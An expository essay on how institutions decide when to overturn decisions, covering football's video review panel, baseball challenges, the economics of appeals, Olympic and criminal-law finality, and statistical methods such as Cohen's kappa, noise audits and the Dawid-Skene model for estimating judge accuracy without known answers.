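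A league could narrow the gap by having officials record which way they lean when they let a call stand, though umpires might object to the league publishing the results. If officials thought 100 of the 367 were probably wrong, fans would know roughly how many likely errors the high standard had left uncorrected.

English football has a similar verdict but no separate label for it. In a match between Newcastle and Arsenal, it looked to many as if Joe Willock had let the ball go out of play before he set up a goal. The Premier League explains that the goal stood because the video assistant referee (VAR) found no conclusive evidence in the available replays that the ball had gone out, which does not establish that it stayed in.

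### A panel that asks two questions

In the Premier League, England's top division, a video assistant referee (VAR) checks goals, penalties and red cards without waiting for an appeal. The Premier League (2026) tells its officials that the referee's call stands unless the VAR considers it a "clear and obvious error" on the evidence readily available. The league adds that the VAR is not there to re-referee incidents.

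For a matter of judgement, such as whether a push was a foul, a VAR who finds a clear and obvious error sends the referee to a pitchside monitor to decide again. The high bar here determines whether the referee takes a second look. The referee doesn't use the monitor for a factual matter such as offside.

Each week the Key Match Incidents panel votes on whether referees' decisions were right, and then on whether the VAR was right to intervene or stay out. The league's clubs created it in 2022 so that the refereeing body would no longer control performance statistics, according to BBC Sport. Three of the panel's five members are former players or coaches, one represents the league and one represents the referees' organisation.

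The two questions can have different answers, as they did several times in one round in November 2026. Gulf News reports that the panel found six mistakes by referees, equalling its record for a single round, but only two missed interventions. The panel agreed unanimously that the referee should have given a penalty in both. In one, a defender pulled an opponent's hair. In the other, the VAR did send the referee to the monitor, but the officials gave no penalty because the attacker was offside. The panel thought the defender had fouled him before any offside offence.

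One of the four remaining mistakes was a missed second yellow card, which a VAR has no power to review. The panel thought the VAR had been right not to intervene in the other three.

One of these was a goal by Everton's Thierno Barry. The question was whether the ball had touched his hand in the build-up. Three of the five members voted that the referee was wrong to allow the goal, yet all five voted that the VAR was right not to overturn it. The panel explained that "on the balance of probability" the ball did accidentally hit Barry's hand, but that the footage was not conclusive. In the formula, *p* was above one half but below the bar. Both verdicts can be right because the panel judged the referee against one half and the VAR against the bar.

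Crystal Palace's late penalty against Liverpool in the same round looks similar but raises a different problem. All five panel members thought the referee was wrong to award it, because the contact between the players was inevitable, but they also thought his error was not clear and obvious. Nobody doubted that there had been contact, so the panel apparently meant that a competent referee might have made the same wrong decision, much as an appeals court may disagree with a finding and still call it a permissible view of the evidence.

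"Clear and obvious" therefore covers two kinds of restraint. With Barry's goal, the officials could not be sure what had happened. With the Palace penalty, they could see what had happened, but the referee's classification was not wrong enough to reverse. The formula supports the first kind of restraint if reversals are disruptive, but it gives less support to the second, because a penalty that five out of five experts consider wrong does as much damage to Liverpool as one that is wildly wrong. The best defence of the second kind is probably that the panel had days to reach its view, and a VAR with a minute to decide could not have been as sure that others would share his view.

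### When the error count is itself a vote

BBC Sport published the panel's totals for the 2025–26 season. The table gives them beside the three previous seasons.

| VAR results, according to the panel | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions overturned | 116 | 110 | 108 | 105 |
| Missed interventions | 27 | 25 | 13 | 20 |
| Wrong interventions | 11 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
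| Referee wrongly rejected the VAR's advice | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total VAR errors | 38 | 31 | 18 | 25 |

The panel also found 29 mistakes by referees in 2025–26 that it thought were not clear enough for the VAR to correct, besides nine missed second yellow cards and three that referees showed wrongly. By the panel's judgment, the 29 are roughly the mistakes that the high bar leaves uncorrected. A VAR who reversed every decision that was more likely wrong than right would probably correct many of them, but would also reverse more correct decisions. Whether the bar is too high depends on how often the VAR would be right in cases just below it, which the totals do not show. The number of wrong interventions is small, but many of the 105 overturned decisions were presumably easy.

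Each error in these counts is there because at least three of the panel's five members voted for it. The panel is the league's reference standard, but its members can be wrong. Newspapers and former officials nevertheless treat the counts as facts. Keith Hackett, who used to run English refereeing, called the six errors in November "totally unacceptable" in Flashscore's *The Verdict*.

Most of the panel's votes are not close. The Premier League's *2026 27 KMI Panel Matchweek 1* (2026) lists every vote from the opening round, and the members were unanimous on both questions in 27 of 29 incidents. One of the 27 was a goal by Manchester City's Josko Gvardiol. An assistant referee had disallowed it, but the VAR found that Gvardiol was onside, so the panel's vote mostly repeated a measurement.

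Close votes matter more when the question is whether the VAR should have intervened. In that opening round, Aston Villa's John McGinn made contact with a Brighton player in the penalty area without playing the ball. Four members thought the referee should have given a penalty, but three thought the VAR was right to stay out. On 1 November, Arsenal's Jurrien Timber pulled Alexander Isak's shirt at Liverpool. Again four members thought it was a penalty, but this time three thought the VAR should have intervened, according to Capital FM's *‘Liverpool denied clear penalty against Arsenal,’ panel rules* (2026). Because of that one-vote difference, only the Timber incident counts as a VAR error.

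It is odd to call an error clear and obvious when two out of five experts, with time to watch the replays, disagree. One could require four votes before counting a VAR error. But the dissenters may see the foul clearly and disagree only about how obvious an error must be, in which case their dissent shows that the standard is unclear, not the foul.

The votes that BBC Sport lists for 2025–26 roughly show how much this affects the season's total. The panel decided 8 of the 20 missed interventions by three votes to two. If one member of the majority had voted the other way in each, there would have been 12. VAR errors rose by 7 that season, from 18 to 25, which is less than the 8 errors that depended on a single vote. The total could also have been higher, because some incidents would have joined the list if one vote had gone the other way.

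These split votes also bear on the league's claim that a high bar makes the VAR more consistent. Only 3 of the same 20 incidents split the panel three to two on whether the referee was wrong. Part of this difference is built in, since nobody would want the VAR to intervene against a decision they thought was right. But a higher bar may make interventions rarer without making them more predictable, because incidents near it will divide people just as incidents near the old one did.

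How worrying a narrow vote is depends on what the members voted about. The ball either touched Barry's hand or it did not, so the three members who thought it did could be mistaken. With a shirt pull, they are deciding how much holding is too much, and a better camera angle would not prove them wrong. The panel decides this based on the laws of the game and how the league expects its matches to be refereed. If the league changed its expectations over a summer, the number of errors could rise or fall even if referees did nothing differently.

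HeadTopics' *Premier League KMI Panel logs joint-record six on-field errors in one weekend* reports that the panel's results also affect referees' pay, through a merit table used for bonuses linked to 50% of their salaries. Scotland's top division scrapped a similar panel in the summer of 2026 because clubs had become frustrated with how its members voted.

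## The costs of correction and the limits placed on appeals

How sure a reviewer should be before reversing a decision depends partly on how much disruption the reversal would cause. Some disruption starts as soon as an appeal begins, and some occurs only if the appeal succeeds.

Delay is the easiest burden of correction to measure. Goal's *Four more Premier League referee errors identified* gives the average stoppage for video review as 64 seconds in 2023–24 and 48 seconds in 2025–26, with that season unfinished. Forty-eight seconds is less than 1% of a 90-minute match, but the stoppage often comes just after a team scores, when the crowd doesn't yet know whether the goal will stand. A US disability claimant waits months at the hearing stage and may have no wages in the meantime. How much a delay matters depends on its length and on what people have to put off.

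An appeal also takes up the time of the reviewer and of the opposing party, who may have done nothing wrong. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) puts the number of appeals in US federal and state courts at about 340,000 a year, of which about three-quarters fail.

People also make plans based on a first decision. If a company dismisses an employee and hires a replacement, the replacement may lose her job if a tribunal orders the company to take the first employee back. The harm from a reversal usually grows with time, as more people come to rely on the first decision.

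Some people appeal because they gain from the appeal itself. Suppose a court orders a company to pay $1 million, and the company can earn 6% a year on the money until the appeal ends. If the appeal takes a year, the company earns $60,000, so an appeal that costs $40,000 is profitable even if it has no chance of success. Courts can add interest to the award, as US federal courts do, which weakens this motive without preventing anyone from appealing.

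Lost trust is the hardest harm to measure. If reviewers often change decisions, people may stop treating a first decision as settled. But people also lose trust when everyone can see a mistake that nobody is allowed to correct, as with Lampard's shot at the 2010 World Cup.

Hearing an appeal causes delay and takes up the reviewer's time, whichever way she rules. This can justify refusing to hear weak cases, but once she has heard a case, it doesn't justify upholding a decision she thinks is wrong. Only the harm that a reversal would add, such as disrupting people's plans, should require stronger grounds for reversing.

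### When an appeal is worth hearing

Shavell argues that an appeal is worth hearing only if its chance of success is above a threshold. Let *q* be the chance of reversal, B the benefit to society of a reversal, and C the total cost of the appeal to both parties and the court. The appeal is worth hearing if

qB > C, or q > C/B

In his example, an appeal costs $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000, so the threshold is 40%.

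This calculation counts every reversal as a benefit. If one reversal in five were wrongful and did $250,000 of harm, the average reversal would be worth $150,000 (0.8 × $250,000 − 0.2 × $250,000), and the threshold would rise to 67%.

The calculation changes if discretionary review, often called leave to appeal, comes before the full appeal. Suppose that this first stage costs $20,000 and shows whether the case is strong, with a 90% chance of reversal, or weak, with a 10% chance. Only the strong cases are worth a full appeal, and each brings a net benefit of $125,000 (0.9 × $250,000 − $100,000). An appellant whose initial chance is *q* turns out to have a strong case with probability (q − 0.1)/0.8. The leave stage is therefore worth its cost if

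$125,000 × (q − 0.1)/0.8 > $20,000

which means *q* must be above about 23%. Above 69%, the court would probably grant leave anyway, so it is cheaper to go straight to the full appeal.

A leave stage therefore makes it worth considering a case with a 30% chance of success, which would not have justified a full appeal. It also saves money on a case with a 50% chance, because the court can drop it if it turns out to be weak. Shavell would let appellants choose between applying for leave and appealing directly, since they know their own chances best. He knew of no legal system that offered both.

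Screening also turns away some appeals that would have succeeded, as another of Shavell's illustrations helps to show. Suppose a quarter of appeals would succeed if the court heard them all. Of the appeals given leave, 70% would succeed, and of those refused it, 15% would have succeeded. Only 18% of appeals then go ahead, which saves a lot of money, but the court has turned away about half of the appeals that would have succeeded (0.82 × 0.15 ≈ 0.12, out of 0.25). Appellants would take that risk by choice under Shavell's proposal, but can't avoid it where leave is compulsory.

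Without a fee, appellants will appeal at a lower chance of reversal than society should accept, because they pay only part of the cost. If the appellant's share of the $100,000 is $40,000, and he too values a reversal at $250,000, he will appeal whenever his chance is above 16%. A $60,000 fee would raise that threshold to 40%. Shavell accepts that large fees conflict with the view that everyone should have access to an appeal. The conflict is serious, because a fee that makes a rich litigant reconsider can stop a poor one from appealing even when the court is almost certain to reverse.

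### Five ways to limit appeals

The people who run an appeal system cannot know an appellant's chance of success in advance, so they base most limits on something easier to observe. Each of these limits excludes some people with good cases.

| Limit | Appeals it discourages or stops | Wronged people it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Quota | Weak appeals by someone with many decisions to contest | Those whose earlier appeals failed |
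| Fee | Appeals worth less to the appellant than they cost | Those with little money or little at stake |
| Deadline | Late appeals, strong or weak | Those who discover the error late |
| Leave to appeal | Appeals that look weak in a short application | Those whose case takes longer to explain |
| Bar on reopening | Every appeal on the protected question | Anyone with a wrong decision on that question |

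### Baseball's quota

A baseball team loses a challenge only when the challenge fails, so each one is a bet. Let G be the gain from a successful challenge, and W the value of still having that challenge later in the game. If the chance of success is *p*, a player should challenge when

pG − (1 − p)W > 0

which simplifies to

p > W/(G + W)

Suppose that keeping a challenge is worth 0.1 runs. If overturning a call would gain the team 0.3 runs, the player should challenge when he is more than 25% sure that the umpire was wrong (0.1/0.4). If it would gain only 0.05 runs, he should be more than 67% sure (0.1/0.15). Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, told his players much the same: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have". (Leverage is how much a moment matters to the result of the game.)

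W falls as the game goes on, because fewer calls remain to challenge. In the ninth inning, normally the last, it is close to zero. Players should therefore challenge more often in the ninth, even when they are less sure that the call was wrong.

The 2026 season fits this prediction. KSL reports that players made 10,557 challenges and won 5,686 of them (54%). Over the season, they averaged 1,005 challenges in each of the first three innings and won 61%. In the ninth they made 1,366, even though many games end before the home team bats in that inning, and won 40%. The ninth inning therefore had fewer overturned calls than an average early inning (about 550 compared with 610).

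These success rates differ from the players' thresholds, because a threshold is the chance of success of the weakest challenge a player would make, while the average includes all the stronger ones. Suppose two teams both challenge whenever they are at least 40% sure. One makes ten challenges with a 90% chance of success and ten with a 40% chance, and expects to win 65% of them. The other makes two with a 90% chance and eighteen with a 40% chance, and expects to win 45%.

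If players judge their chances correctly, their average success rate is only an upper limit on any threshold they share. The threshold was at most 40% in the ninth inning, so W was at most two-thirds of G. It could have been as high as 61% in the early innings, but it could also have been much lower, so the two averages alone do not prove that players lowered their standard. The rise in failed challenges, from about 390 in a typical early inning to about 820 in the ninth, is better evidence that they did. But a different mix of challengers could explain part of the change, since catchers won 59% of their challenges over the season and batters won only 49%.

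A quota restrains teams because they have many calls to contest. A benefit claimant usually has only one decision to contest, so losing the right to a later appeal would make almost no difference to her. With W at zero, she should appeal however weak her case is. An office could apply a quota to a law firm that handles thousands of claims, but a client with a good case might then lose the right to appeal because the firm had lost appeals for other clients.

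### A deadline of one minute

Deadlines let other people rely on a decision once a fixed time has passed. They apply however strong an appeal is, which mattered a great deal in the women's floor final at the 2024 Paris Olympics.

The American gymnast Jordan Chiles competed last and scored 13.666, behind Romania's Ana Maria Bărbosu, who had 13.700. Chiles's coach asked for a review, and the senior jury raised her score to 13.766, which gave her the bronze medal. The Romanians took the case to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), which had set up a special panel for the Olympics. Coaches had one minute to ask for a review. According to *Awarding of the bronze medal in the women's artistic gymnastics floor exercise* (2026), a Swiss Federal Supreme Court press release on the later proceedings, the panel found that Chiles's coach had asked one minute and four seconds after the score appeared.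 The panel then restored the score of 13.666. Bărbosu received the medal in Bucharest the following week, as CBS News' *Gymnast Jordan Chiles granted appeal in Olympic bronze medal ruling* recounts.

By enforcing the deadline, the panel restored the lower score, which the senior jury had already rejected, without finding that Chiles's routine deserved it. The argument for strict enforcement is that every extension needs its own limit. If officials forgive four seconds, another coach will ask them to forgive eight. But a strict deadline depends on accurate timing, and the gymnastics federation had no proper system for checking the time. The Swiss court called this "gross negligence", according to Sportlegis' *The Jordan Chiles CAS Award from the Paris Olympics* (2026).

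Chiles then faced further time limits. She sent CAS new evidence the day after it announced its decision, but CAS says it cannot reopen a closed case unless all the parties agree, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘New evidence’ gives Jordan Chiles a chance* (2026). She also objected that the head of the panel was representing Romania in unrelated cases. The Swiss court held that she had raised this too late, because she could have read his CV on the CAS website during the proceedings, and that the objection would have failed anyway. A time limit on such objections stops people from holding one back until they know whether they have lost.

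Chiles succeeded with a request for revision. Swiss law requires such a request to rest on new evidence that could change the result and that the party could not reasonably have obtained earlier. An independent documentary crew had filmed the coach at the inquiry desk, and neither Chiles nor USA Gymnastics had known the footage existed. CAS had also notified them of the case three days late.

In January 2026, the Swiss court annulled the part of the award that concerned Chiles and sent the case back to CAS. The court considered only whether the footage could lead the panel to a different answer, and did not decide whether her coach had been on time. This is a triggering standard, as defined earlier. Chiles's law firm, Homburger, says this was only the sixth time the court had granted revision of an arbitration award.

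The medal is still in dispute. In November 2026, CAS said the parties had asked that no hearing be held before May 2027, according to *Gymnastics-Olympic medallist Barbosu suspended for two years for whereabouts failures*, a Straits Times report on an unrelated anti-doping case. By May 2027, the dispute over four seconds will have lasted 33 months.

### Results that tribunals will not reopen

CAS held that it could not review another decision from the same final. Sabrina Maneca-Voinea, also of Romania, scored 13.700 after losing a tenth of a point for stepping outside the floor. She said she had stayed inside. If she was right, she should have scored 13.800 and won the bronze medal. The Swiss court also declined to examine the penalty, because it concerned the rules of the game.

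Under the field-of-play doctrine, tribunals do not revisit what officials decide during a competition unless there is something like bad faith or arbitrariness. The dispute over the request to review Chiles's score fell outside the doctrine because it was about whether the request had missed a deadline. The result is odd because tribunals can review whether a coach spoke in time but generally not whether a foot crossed a line, which a good camera angle might settle more easily. The doctrine's best defence is that officials make an enormous number of decisions during competitions, and even if tribunals reopened only the clear errors, they would still have to hear arguments about which errors were clear.

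A much larger dispute in 2026 depended on the same doctrine. In the final of the 2025 Africa Cup of Nations, played in January 2026, Senegal's players walked off in protest at a late penalty for Morocco. They returned, the referee restarted the match, and Senegal won 1–0 after extra time. The African football confederation's appeal board later ruled that Senegal had forfeited the match by leaving, and awarded Morocco a 3–0 win. CAS gave the title back to Senegal on 24 November because only the referee could decide whether to resume play, Gallagher (2026) reports in *CAS restores Senegal’s AFCON title as Morocco vows challenge*.

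The panel checked whether the referee had acted arbitrarily and concluded that he had not. It also noted that the confederation had already punished Senegal's federation, its coach and some players in separate proceedings, according to the Ghanaian Times' *CAS declares Senegal rightful AFCON 2025 champions*. The walk-off was therefore punished even though the result stood. Despite a rule meant to settle results on the field, this one was still unsettled after ten months, since Morocco's federation promised a further legal challenge.

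### Finality in criminal law

A bar on reopening is harder to defend in criminal law, because years in prison matter more than a medal. The American law professor Paul Bator gave the classic defence in *Finality in Criminal Law and Federal Habeas Corpus for State Prisoners* (1963). Habeas corpus is a procedure by which a prisoner asks a court to decide whether his imprisonment is lawful. Bator objected to federal judges using it to decide again what state courts had already decided, which *Brown v. Allen* allowed.

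He argued that if the possibility of error were enough to reopen a case, no case would ever end, because any further court could err too. He proposed asking instead whether the state courts had given the prisoner a full and fair chance to make his case. If they had, a federal judge should leave the result alone, but she should step in if a mob had intimidated the jury and the state courts had done nothing about it.

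Bator also thought that endless review did harm. It takes judges and lawyers away from other cases, and a retrial years later depends on witnesses who may have forgotten what they saw. He argued that punishment deters less when it is never quite certain, and that a prisoner cannot begin to reform until he accepts that he was justly convicted. The argument about reform does not apply to a prisoner who is innocent.

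Bator's argument is strongest when the second court would consider the same evidence as the first and be no better at judging it, and much weaker when better evidence turns up later. DNA testing, which courts began to use in the 1980s, can show decades after a trial that a bloodstain came from someone else. The federal judge Henry Friendly shared many of Bator's worries, but in *Is Innocence Irrelevant?* (1970) he proposed that a prisoner should usually be able to reopen a conviction if he could also make a plausible case that he was innocent. US law has moved partly in this direction. Since 1996, state prisoners have generally had one year to bring a habeas case in federal court, but in *McQuiggin v. Perkins* (2013) the Supreme Court held that a sufficiently convincing showing of innocence can overcome a missed deadline.

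The harm done by finality depends on how many innocent people remain in prison when their appeals end. Counting exonerations underestimates this number because few people keep looking for errors in most old cases. Samuel Gross and colleagues partly avoided this problem in *Rate of False Conviction of Criminal Defendants Who Are Sentenced to Death* (2014) by studying death sentences, which lawyers and courts examine unusually closely while the prisoner may still be executed. Most prisoners eventually leave death row for a life sentence, and exonerations then become much rarer.

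Gross and colleagues studied 7,482 people whom US courts sentenced to death between 1973 and 2004. By the end of that period, 117 of them (1.6%) had been exonerated, but many of those sentenced had spent only a few years under threat of execution. The researchers therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when they can follow some patients for longer than others. They counted each prisoner only for as long as the threat lasted, and estimated that at least 4.1% would be exonerated if everyone stayed on death row indefinitely.

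They consider this a conservative estimate of how many were innocent, since even a long and careful search will miss some people. Exonerations can also be wrong, so a few of the 117 may have been guilty. The figure may not apply to other crimes. Police under pressure to solve a murder may make more mistakes than they would over a burglary, or courts may take more care when a life is at stake.

At a rate of 4.1%, about 307 of the 7,482 prisoners were innocent, 190 more than were exonerated. One chance in 24 is more than the bare possibility of error that Bator rightly said cannot justify endless review. By Shavell's rule, even a hearing for every prisoner on death row would be worthwhile if it reliably identified the innocent and if saving one of them was worth more than about 24 (1/0.041) times the cost of a hearing.

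### Alternatives to reopening a case

If a wrong decision is easy to reverse in practice, the affected person may not need an appeal. A learner driver whom an examiner wrongly fails can take the test again. A retest is cheaper than an inquiry into what the examiner saw, and it is probably a better test of whether the learner can drive. In Britain, even a successful appeal cannot turn a fail into a pass, though it may earn the candidate a free retest. A fresh attempt can replace an appeal when the thing to be judged still exists and the wait does little harm. Chiles did not have that option because an Olympic final cannot be repeated, and a new trial cannot give a prisoner back the years he has served.

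Compensation can help when it makes up for most of the loss and when taking the benefit away from someone else would be unfair. After a judging scandal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, officials gave a Canadian figure skating pair a second set of gold medals and let the Russian winners keep theirs. The CAS panel in the Chiles case wrote that it would have liked to give bronze medals to all three gymnasts but did not have the power. Compensation avoids upsetting other people's plans, but it does little to shorten the delay or save the reviewer's time, because someone still has to establish that there was an error.

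An institution can also let past decisions stand and correct its practice for the future. Leeds United's Gabriel Gudmundsson was sent off in a Premier League match after wrongly receiving a second yellow card, which the video referee had no power to review. Goal reported that the rule would change from the following season. The change will not help Leeds in the match they played with ten men, but replaying it months later would disrupt the league for a small gain in accuracy.

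Correcting an error only for future cases is much harder to accept when the person already wronged is still suffering from it. In *Ramos v. Louisiana* (2020), the US Supreme Court held that a jury must be unanimous to convict someone of a serious crime. Louisiana and Oregon had allowed convictions by ten votes to two. A year later, in *Edwards v. Vannoy*, the Court refused to let prisoners whose convictions were already final use the new rule in federal habeas cases. The states remained free to reopen those convictions. In 2022, Oregon's highest court applied the rule to them, but Louisiana's declined to do so.

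## Measuring accuracy without an answer key

The earlier examples assumed that the court got one decision in ten wrong. A real court can't look up its error rate, because that would require a list of the right answers, but it can have two judges decide the same cases separately and count how often they differ.

Suppose each case has one right answer out of two. Whenever the judges disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, and when they agree, they are either both right or both wrong. Therefore

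average error rate = d/2 + b

where d is the share of cases on which they disagree and b is the share that both get wrong. Anyone can count d, but counting b requires knowing the truth. Two judges who disagree on 20% of cases are wrong at least 10% of the time on average, and they could be wrong much more often.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two judges can agree often simply because one answer is much more common than the other. If each rejected 90% of applications at random, they would agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, now called Cohen's kappa, that allows for this:

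κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each decided at random but kept the same overall rates. Kappa is 1 if they always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

An experiment at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, produced a small table of results to try this on. Researchers submit papers, and committees of other researchers decide which to accept. In 2014, the two people running the selection sent about a tenth of the papers to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) gives the results for the 166 papers that completed the process.

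| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 | 44 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 | 122 |
| Total | 43 | 123 | 166 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, so pₒ is 0.741. By chance they would both have accepted 43/166 × 44/166 of the papers and both rejected 123/166 × 122/166, which makes pₑ 0.613. Kappa is then

(0.741 − 0.613)/(1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33

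The two committees disagreed on 43 papers (25.9%), and each rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Their level of agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect.

The table doesn't show how many of the 123 agreed decisions were right. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept papers based on the number of references. Those committees would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1, but their decisions would have nothing to do with the quality of the research. Likewise, in the benefit office where every examiner discounts pain by the same excessive amount, agreement between examiners doesn't show that their decisions are right.

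Cortes and Lawrence go further and argue that some inconsistency may be welcome if errors are unavoidable. When committees make different errors, a paper wrongly rejected by one may be accepted by another, which could not happen if they all wrongly rejected the same kind of paper. This is a fair argument for conferences, which are numerous, but not for benefit claims where the claimant has only one office to apply to.

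### Noise audits

A noise audit extends the comparison to many judges. An organisation gives several people the same cases, has them decide without consulting one another, and measures how much their answers differ.

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes an audit of an insurance company. Executives wrote realistic cases, and underwriters, who set premiums, each priced them independently. For every pair of underwriters who had priced the same case, the researchers divided the difference between the two premiums by their average. Executives expected about 10%. The median was 55%, as with premiums of $9,500 and $16,700. For claims adjusters, who estimate what a claim will cost the company, the median was 43%.

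Nobody had to know the right premium to find this out. The two premiums in the example are $7,200 apart, so whatever the right one was, the two underwriters' errors add up to at least $7,200. But this kind of audit can't detect bias, because a shared error that lowered every premium by $5,000 would leave the differences between them unchanged.

### The same paper before two committees

By 2021, NeurIPS was receiving more than 9,000 papers a year, and many researchers complained that its decisions had become more arbitrary. To test this, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the 2014 experiment, which they call a type of noise audit, and reported the results in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). They sent each of 882 papers to two committees, neither of which knew that the other existed.

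The committees disagreed on 203 papers (23.0%), and 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Kappa is about 0.35, so the process was about as noisy as in 2014. However, the 679 agreements include 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. Both committees would presumably have rejected most of these, but neither had finished deciding. Without them, the disagreement rate rises to 26.6% and kappa falls to 0.31.

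The experiment also shows why a disagreement rate needs a baseline. If NeurIPS had accepted only the papers that committees picked out for special presentation, the disagreement rate would have fallen sharply, to 5.4% (48 papers), because both committees would have rejected nearly everything. One would have accepted 29 papers and the other 25, with only 3 in common, and kappa would have been 0.08.

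If each paper had a right answer, the committees' average error rate was at least 11.5%, half the 23.0% rate at which they disagreed. But many papers may not have had one. The organisers asked senior committee members about the 203 papers on which the committees disagreed, and received replies about only 99 of them. In 48% of the replies, the member said that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In another 45%, the member stood by their own committee, and in 7% the member thought the other committee was right. Even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when asked which of their joint papers was better.

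Some of the disagreements involved a clear mistake, such as an incorrect proof that one committee noticed and the other missed. The conference accepted any paper that at least one committee wanted, unless it had a "fatal flaw", and rejected four papers for that reason. For those four, the organisers had better evidence than a count of votes, because other people can check whether a proof is wrong.

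Cortes and Lawrence used a statistical model to split each 2014 score into three parts: the quality that the paper's reviewers agree on, how generous the reviewer is in general, and a remainder specific to that reviewer's view of that paper. The variances (a measure of spread) were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27 respectively. Adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers therefore removes less than a tenth of the variation, and about half of what remains is individual opinion.

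They call the shared part "objective quality", but it would include any prejudice the reviewers share. As an outside check, they compared the scores with the papers' citations seven years later. The correlation was 0.05 among accepted papers, which was not significant, and 0.22 among the rejected papers they could trace. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at spotting strong ones.

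That conclusion needs some caution because citations measure influence, not quality, and the accepted papers had already been selected on their scores, which tends to weaken any correlation among them. Still, the most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones, which could not have been discovered by measuring how often the committees agreed.

### Estimating the truth and the judges together

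With three or more judges, it is sometimes possible to estimate how accurate each one is without knowing any right answers. The standard method comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who had patients' medical records in mind. If someone knew the right answers, working out each judge's error rates would just be counting. If someone knew the error rates, working out the likely answers would be a matter of weighting the judges. The method goes back and forth between the two:

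1. Guess the right answer in each case, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as true, and work out how common each answer is and how often each judge errs.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate how likely each answer is in each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle down.

Step 2 keeps separate error rates for each true answer, because a judge may often miss sick patients but rarely call a healthy one sick. Step 3 uses the formula

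P(k is true) ∝ πₖ × θ₁ₖ × θ₂ₖ × θ₃ₖ …

where πₖ is the share of all cases in which k is true, and θ₁ₖ is the chance that the first judge would give the answer she gave if k were true. The sign ∝ means that one works this out for every possible answer and then scales the results to add up to 100%.

Suppose that half of the claimants at a benefit office are unable to work. Examiner Ann is wrong 5% of the time, and Bob and Carl are each wrong 30% of the time. Ann thinks a particular claimant can't work, and the other two think he can. The odds that Ann is right are

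(0.95/0.05) × (0.30/0.70)² ≈ 3.5

or about 78%. A majority vote would have refused the claim, while this method sides with the one reliable examiner.

It may seem like cheating to say that Ann is reliable when nobody has the answers. The information comes from how often the examiners agree with one another. Take the simple case in which each examiner errs equally often in both directions. For any two of them, let s be the share of claims on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree. If their errors are independent, then

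s(Ann, Bob) = (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b)

where a and b are now Ann's and Bob's error rates. The same holds for the other pairs, so one can solve for Ann's:

(1 − 2a)² = s(Ann, Bob) × s(Ann, Carl)/s(Bob, Carl)

Ann agrees with each of the others on 68% of claims, so s is 0.36 for both pairs. Bob and Carl agree on only 58%, so their s is 0.16. The right-hand side is then 0.81, so 1 − 2a is 0.9 and Ann's error rate is 5%. The same calculation gives 30% each for Bob and Carl. Roughly speaking, Ann's error rate comes out lower because the other two agree with her more than with each other.

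The figures fit equally well if Ann is wrong 95% of the time and the others 70%, so someone has to assume that the examiners do better than chance. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, build a weak version of this assumption into their software, which uses a starting estimate that each judge is right about 60% of the time. They do this partly because the original procedure often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible. They add that the method estimates the true category only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". It will produce a probability that a post is hateful even if the rule doesn't settle whether the post is hateful.

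### When judges share their mistakes

The method depends on the judges' errors being independent once the truth is given. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this the key assumption and describes the model as a simplified but very useful version of reality. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) mentions another assumption, that each judge behaves the same way throughout, which an examiner who gets careless late in the day would break. Independence means that

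P(all the answers | truth) = P(first answer | truth) × P(second answer | truth) × …

Suppose Bob and Carl both rely on the same medical reports and always give the same answer, so their s is 1. Each is still wrong on 30% of claims and still agrees with Ann on 68%. The formula now attributes every disagreement to Ann, giving her an error rate of 32% and giving Bob and Carl, the least accurate examiners, error rates of zero.

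| | True error rate | Estimate if errors are independent | Estimate if Bob and Carl share half their cases | Estimate if they share all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 5% | 5% | 26% | 32% |
| Bob and Carl | 30% | 30% | 12% | 0% |

The middle case assumes that Bob and Carl give the same answer on half of the claims and err independently on the rest. That is enough to make Ann look like the least accurate of the three.

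The three examiners' answers would not reveal the problem, because a perfect Bob and Carl would produce exactly the same data. Adding other examiners who don't use those reports could reveal it, since Bob and Carl would agree with each other far more than their agreement with everyone else could explain. But if every examiner relies on the same faulty report, their shared error looks just like the truth, however many examiners there are.

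Errors can also bunch together because some cases are harder than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a guide for researchers who use AI models to label text, describes an extension called GLAD that allows for this:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the judge's ability and β is how easy the case is. When β is close to zero, even a very able judge does little better than a coin toss. This helps if hard cases leave judges guessing, but not if a misleading document pushes them all to the same wrong answer, because their agreement would lead the method to rate the case as easy. AI models trained on much of the same text could well have this problem.

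*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses a related formula to estimate how often an image-recognition system fails on a particular kind of image when the labels for those images may be wrong. The first part gives the answer if the system's errors and the labelling errors are unrelated. The rest corrects for any difference in the system's error rate between correctly and wrongly labelled images. Calculating that correction requires a set of images with the trustworthy labels that were missing to begin with.

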